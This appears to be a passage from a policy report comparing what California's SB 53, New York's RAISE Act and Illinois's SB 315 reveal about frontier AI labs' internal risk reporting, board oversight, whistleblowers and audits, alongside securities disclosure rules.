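The public also learns little about models that a lab uses only internally. According to a California Legislature analysis, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule. Amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The attack on Hugging Face falls within this gap because it happened during internal testing.

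SB 53 may do more to inform directors than to inform outsiders. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that whistleblowers can sue if the company retaliates. Private parties can't sue over the law's other requirements. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is trivial for these companies, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

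How strictly California applies the law will matter elsewhere too, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*. (One of the co-authors is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now an Anthropic executive.)

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds little to what outsiders can learn about a lab's board. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and notify regulators of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

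Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, could add more. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California legislators had planned audits from 2030 but dropped them before passing SB 53, a California Legislature analysis shows. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a committee met, what it received and whether management did what the committee asked.

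The value of an audit depends on what it covers. If auditors check only whether a lab followed its own framework, they can't fault the lab for giving its committee no staff unless the framework promised some. Anthropic's May 2025 framework already provided for outside reviews, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned that the new laws will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously and don't let companies treat compliance as a formality.

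| Sign | What the three laws will show |
|---|---|
| Blocked or delayed releases | Nothing directly. Auditors in Illinois may see the records from 2028 |
| The committee's own staff | Whatever the lab's framework describes, in California since January 2026 and in New York from January 2027 |
| Access to safety teams | Reporting lines, if the framework describes them. Directors at large developers receive employees' anonymous reports under California's law, but the public does not |
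| Right to publish | Nothing, unless the lab includes it in its framework |
| Protection from removal | Nothing, unless the lab includes it in its framework |
| Reasons for resignation | Nothing |

Securities law covers some of what these laws leave out. A company that sells shares to the public must file its charter, so outsiders can read in Anthropic's charter who can remove its directors. When a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must disclose the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director sent about it. This rule has applied to Anthropic's directors since November. It does not appear to cover the trustees, who are not directors, and it will not cover OpenAI unless the company lists its shares.
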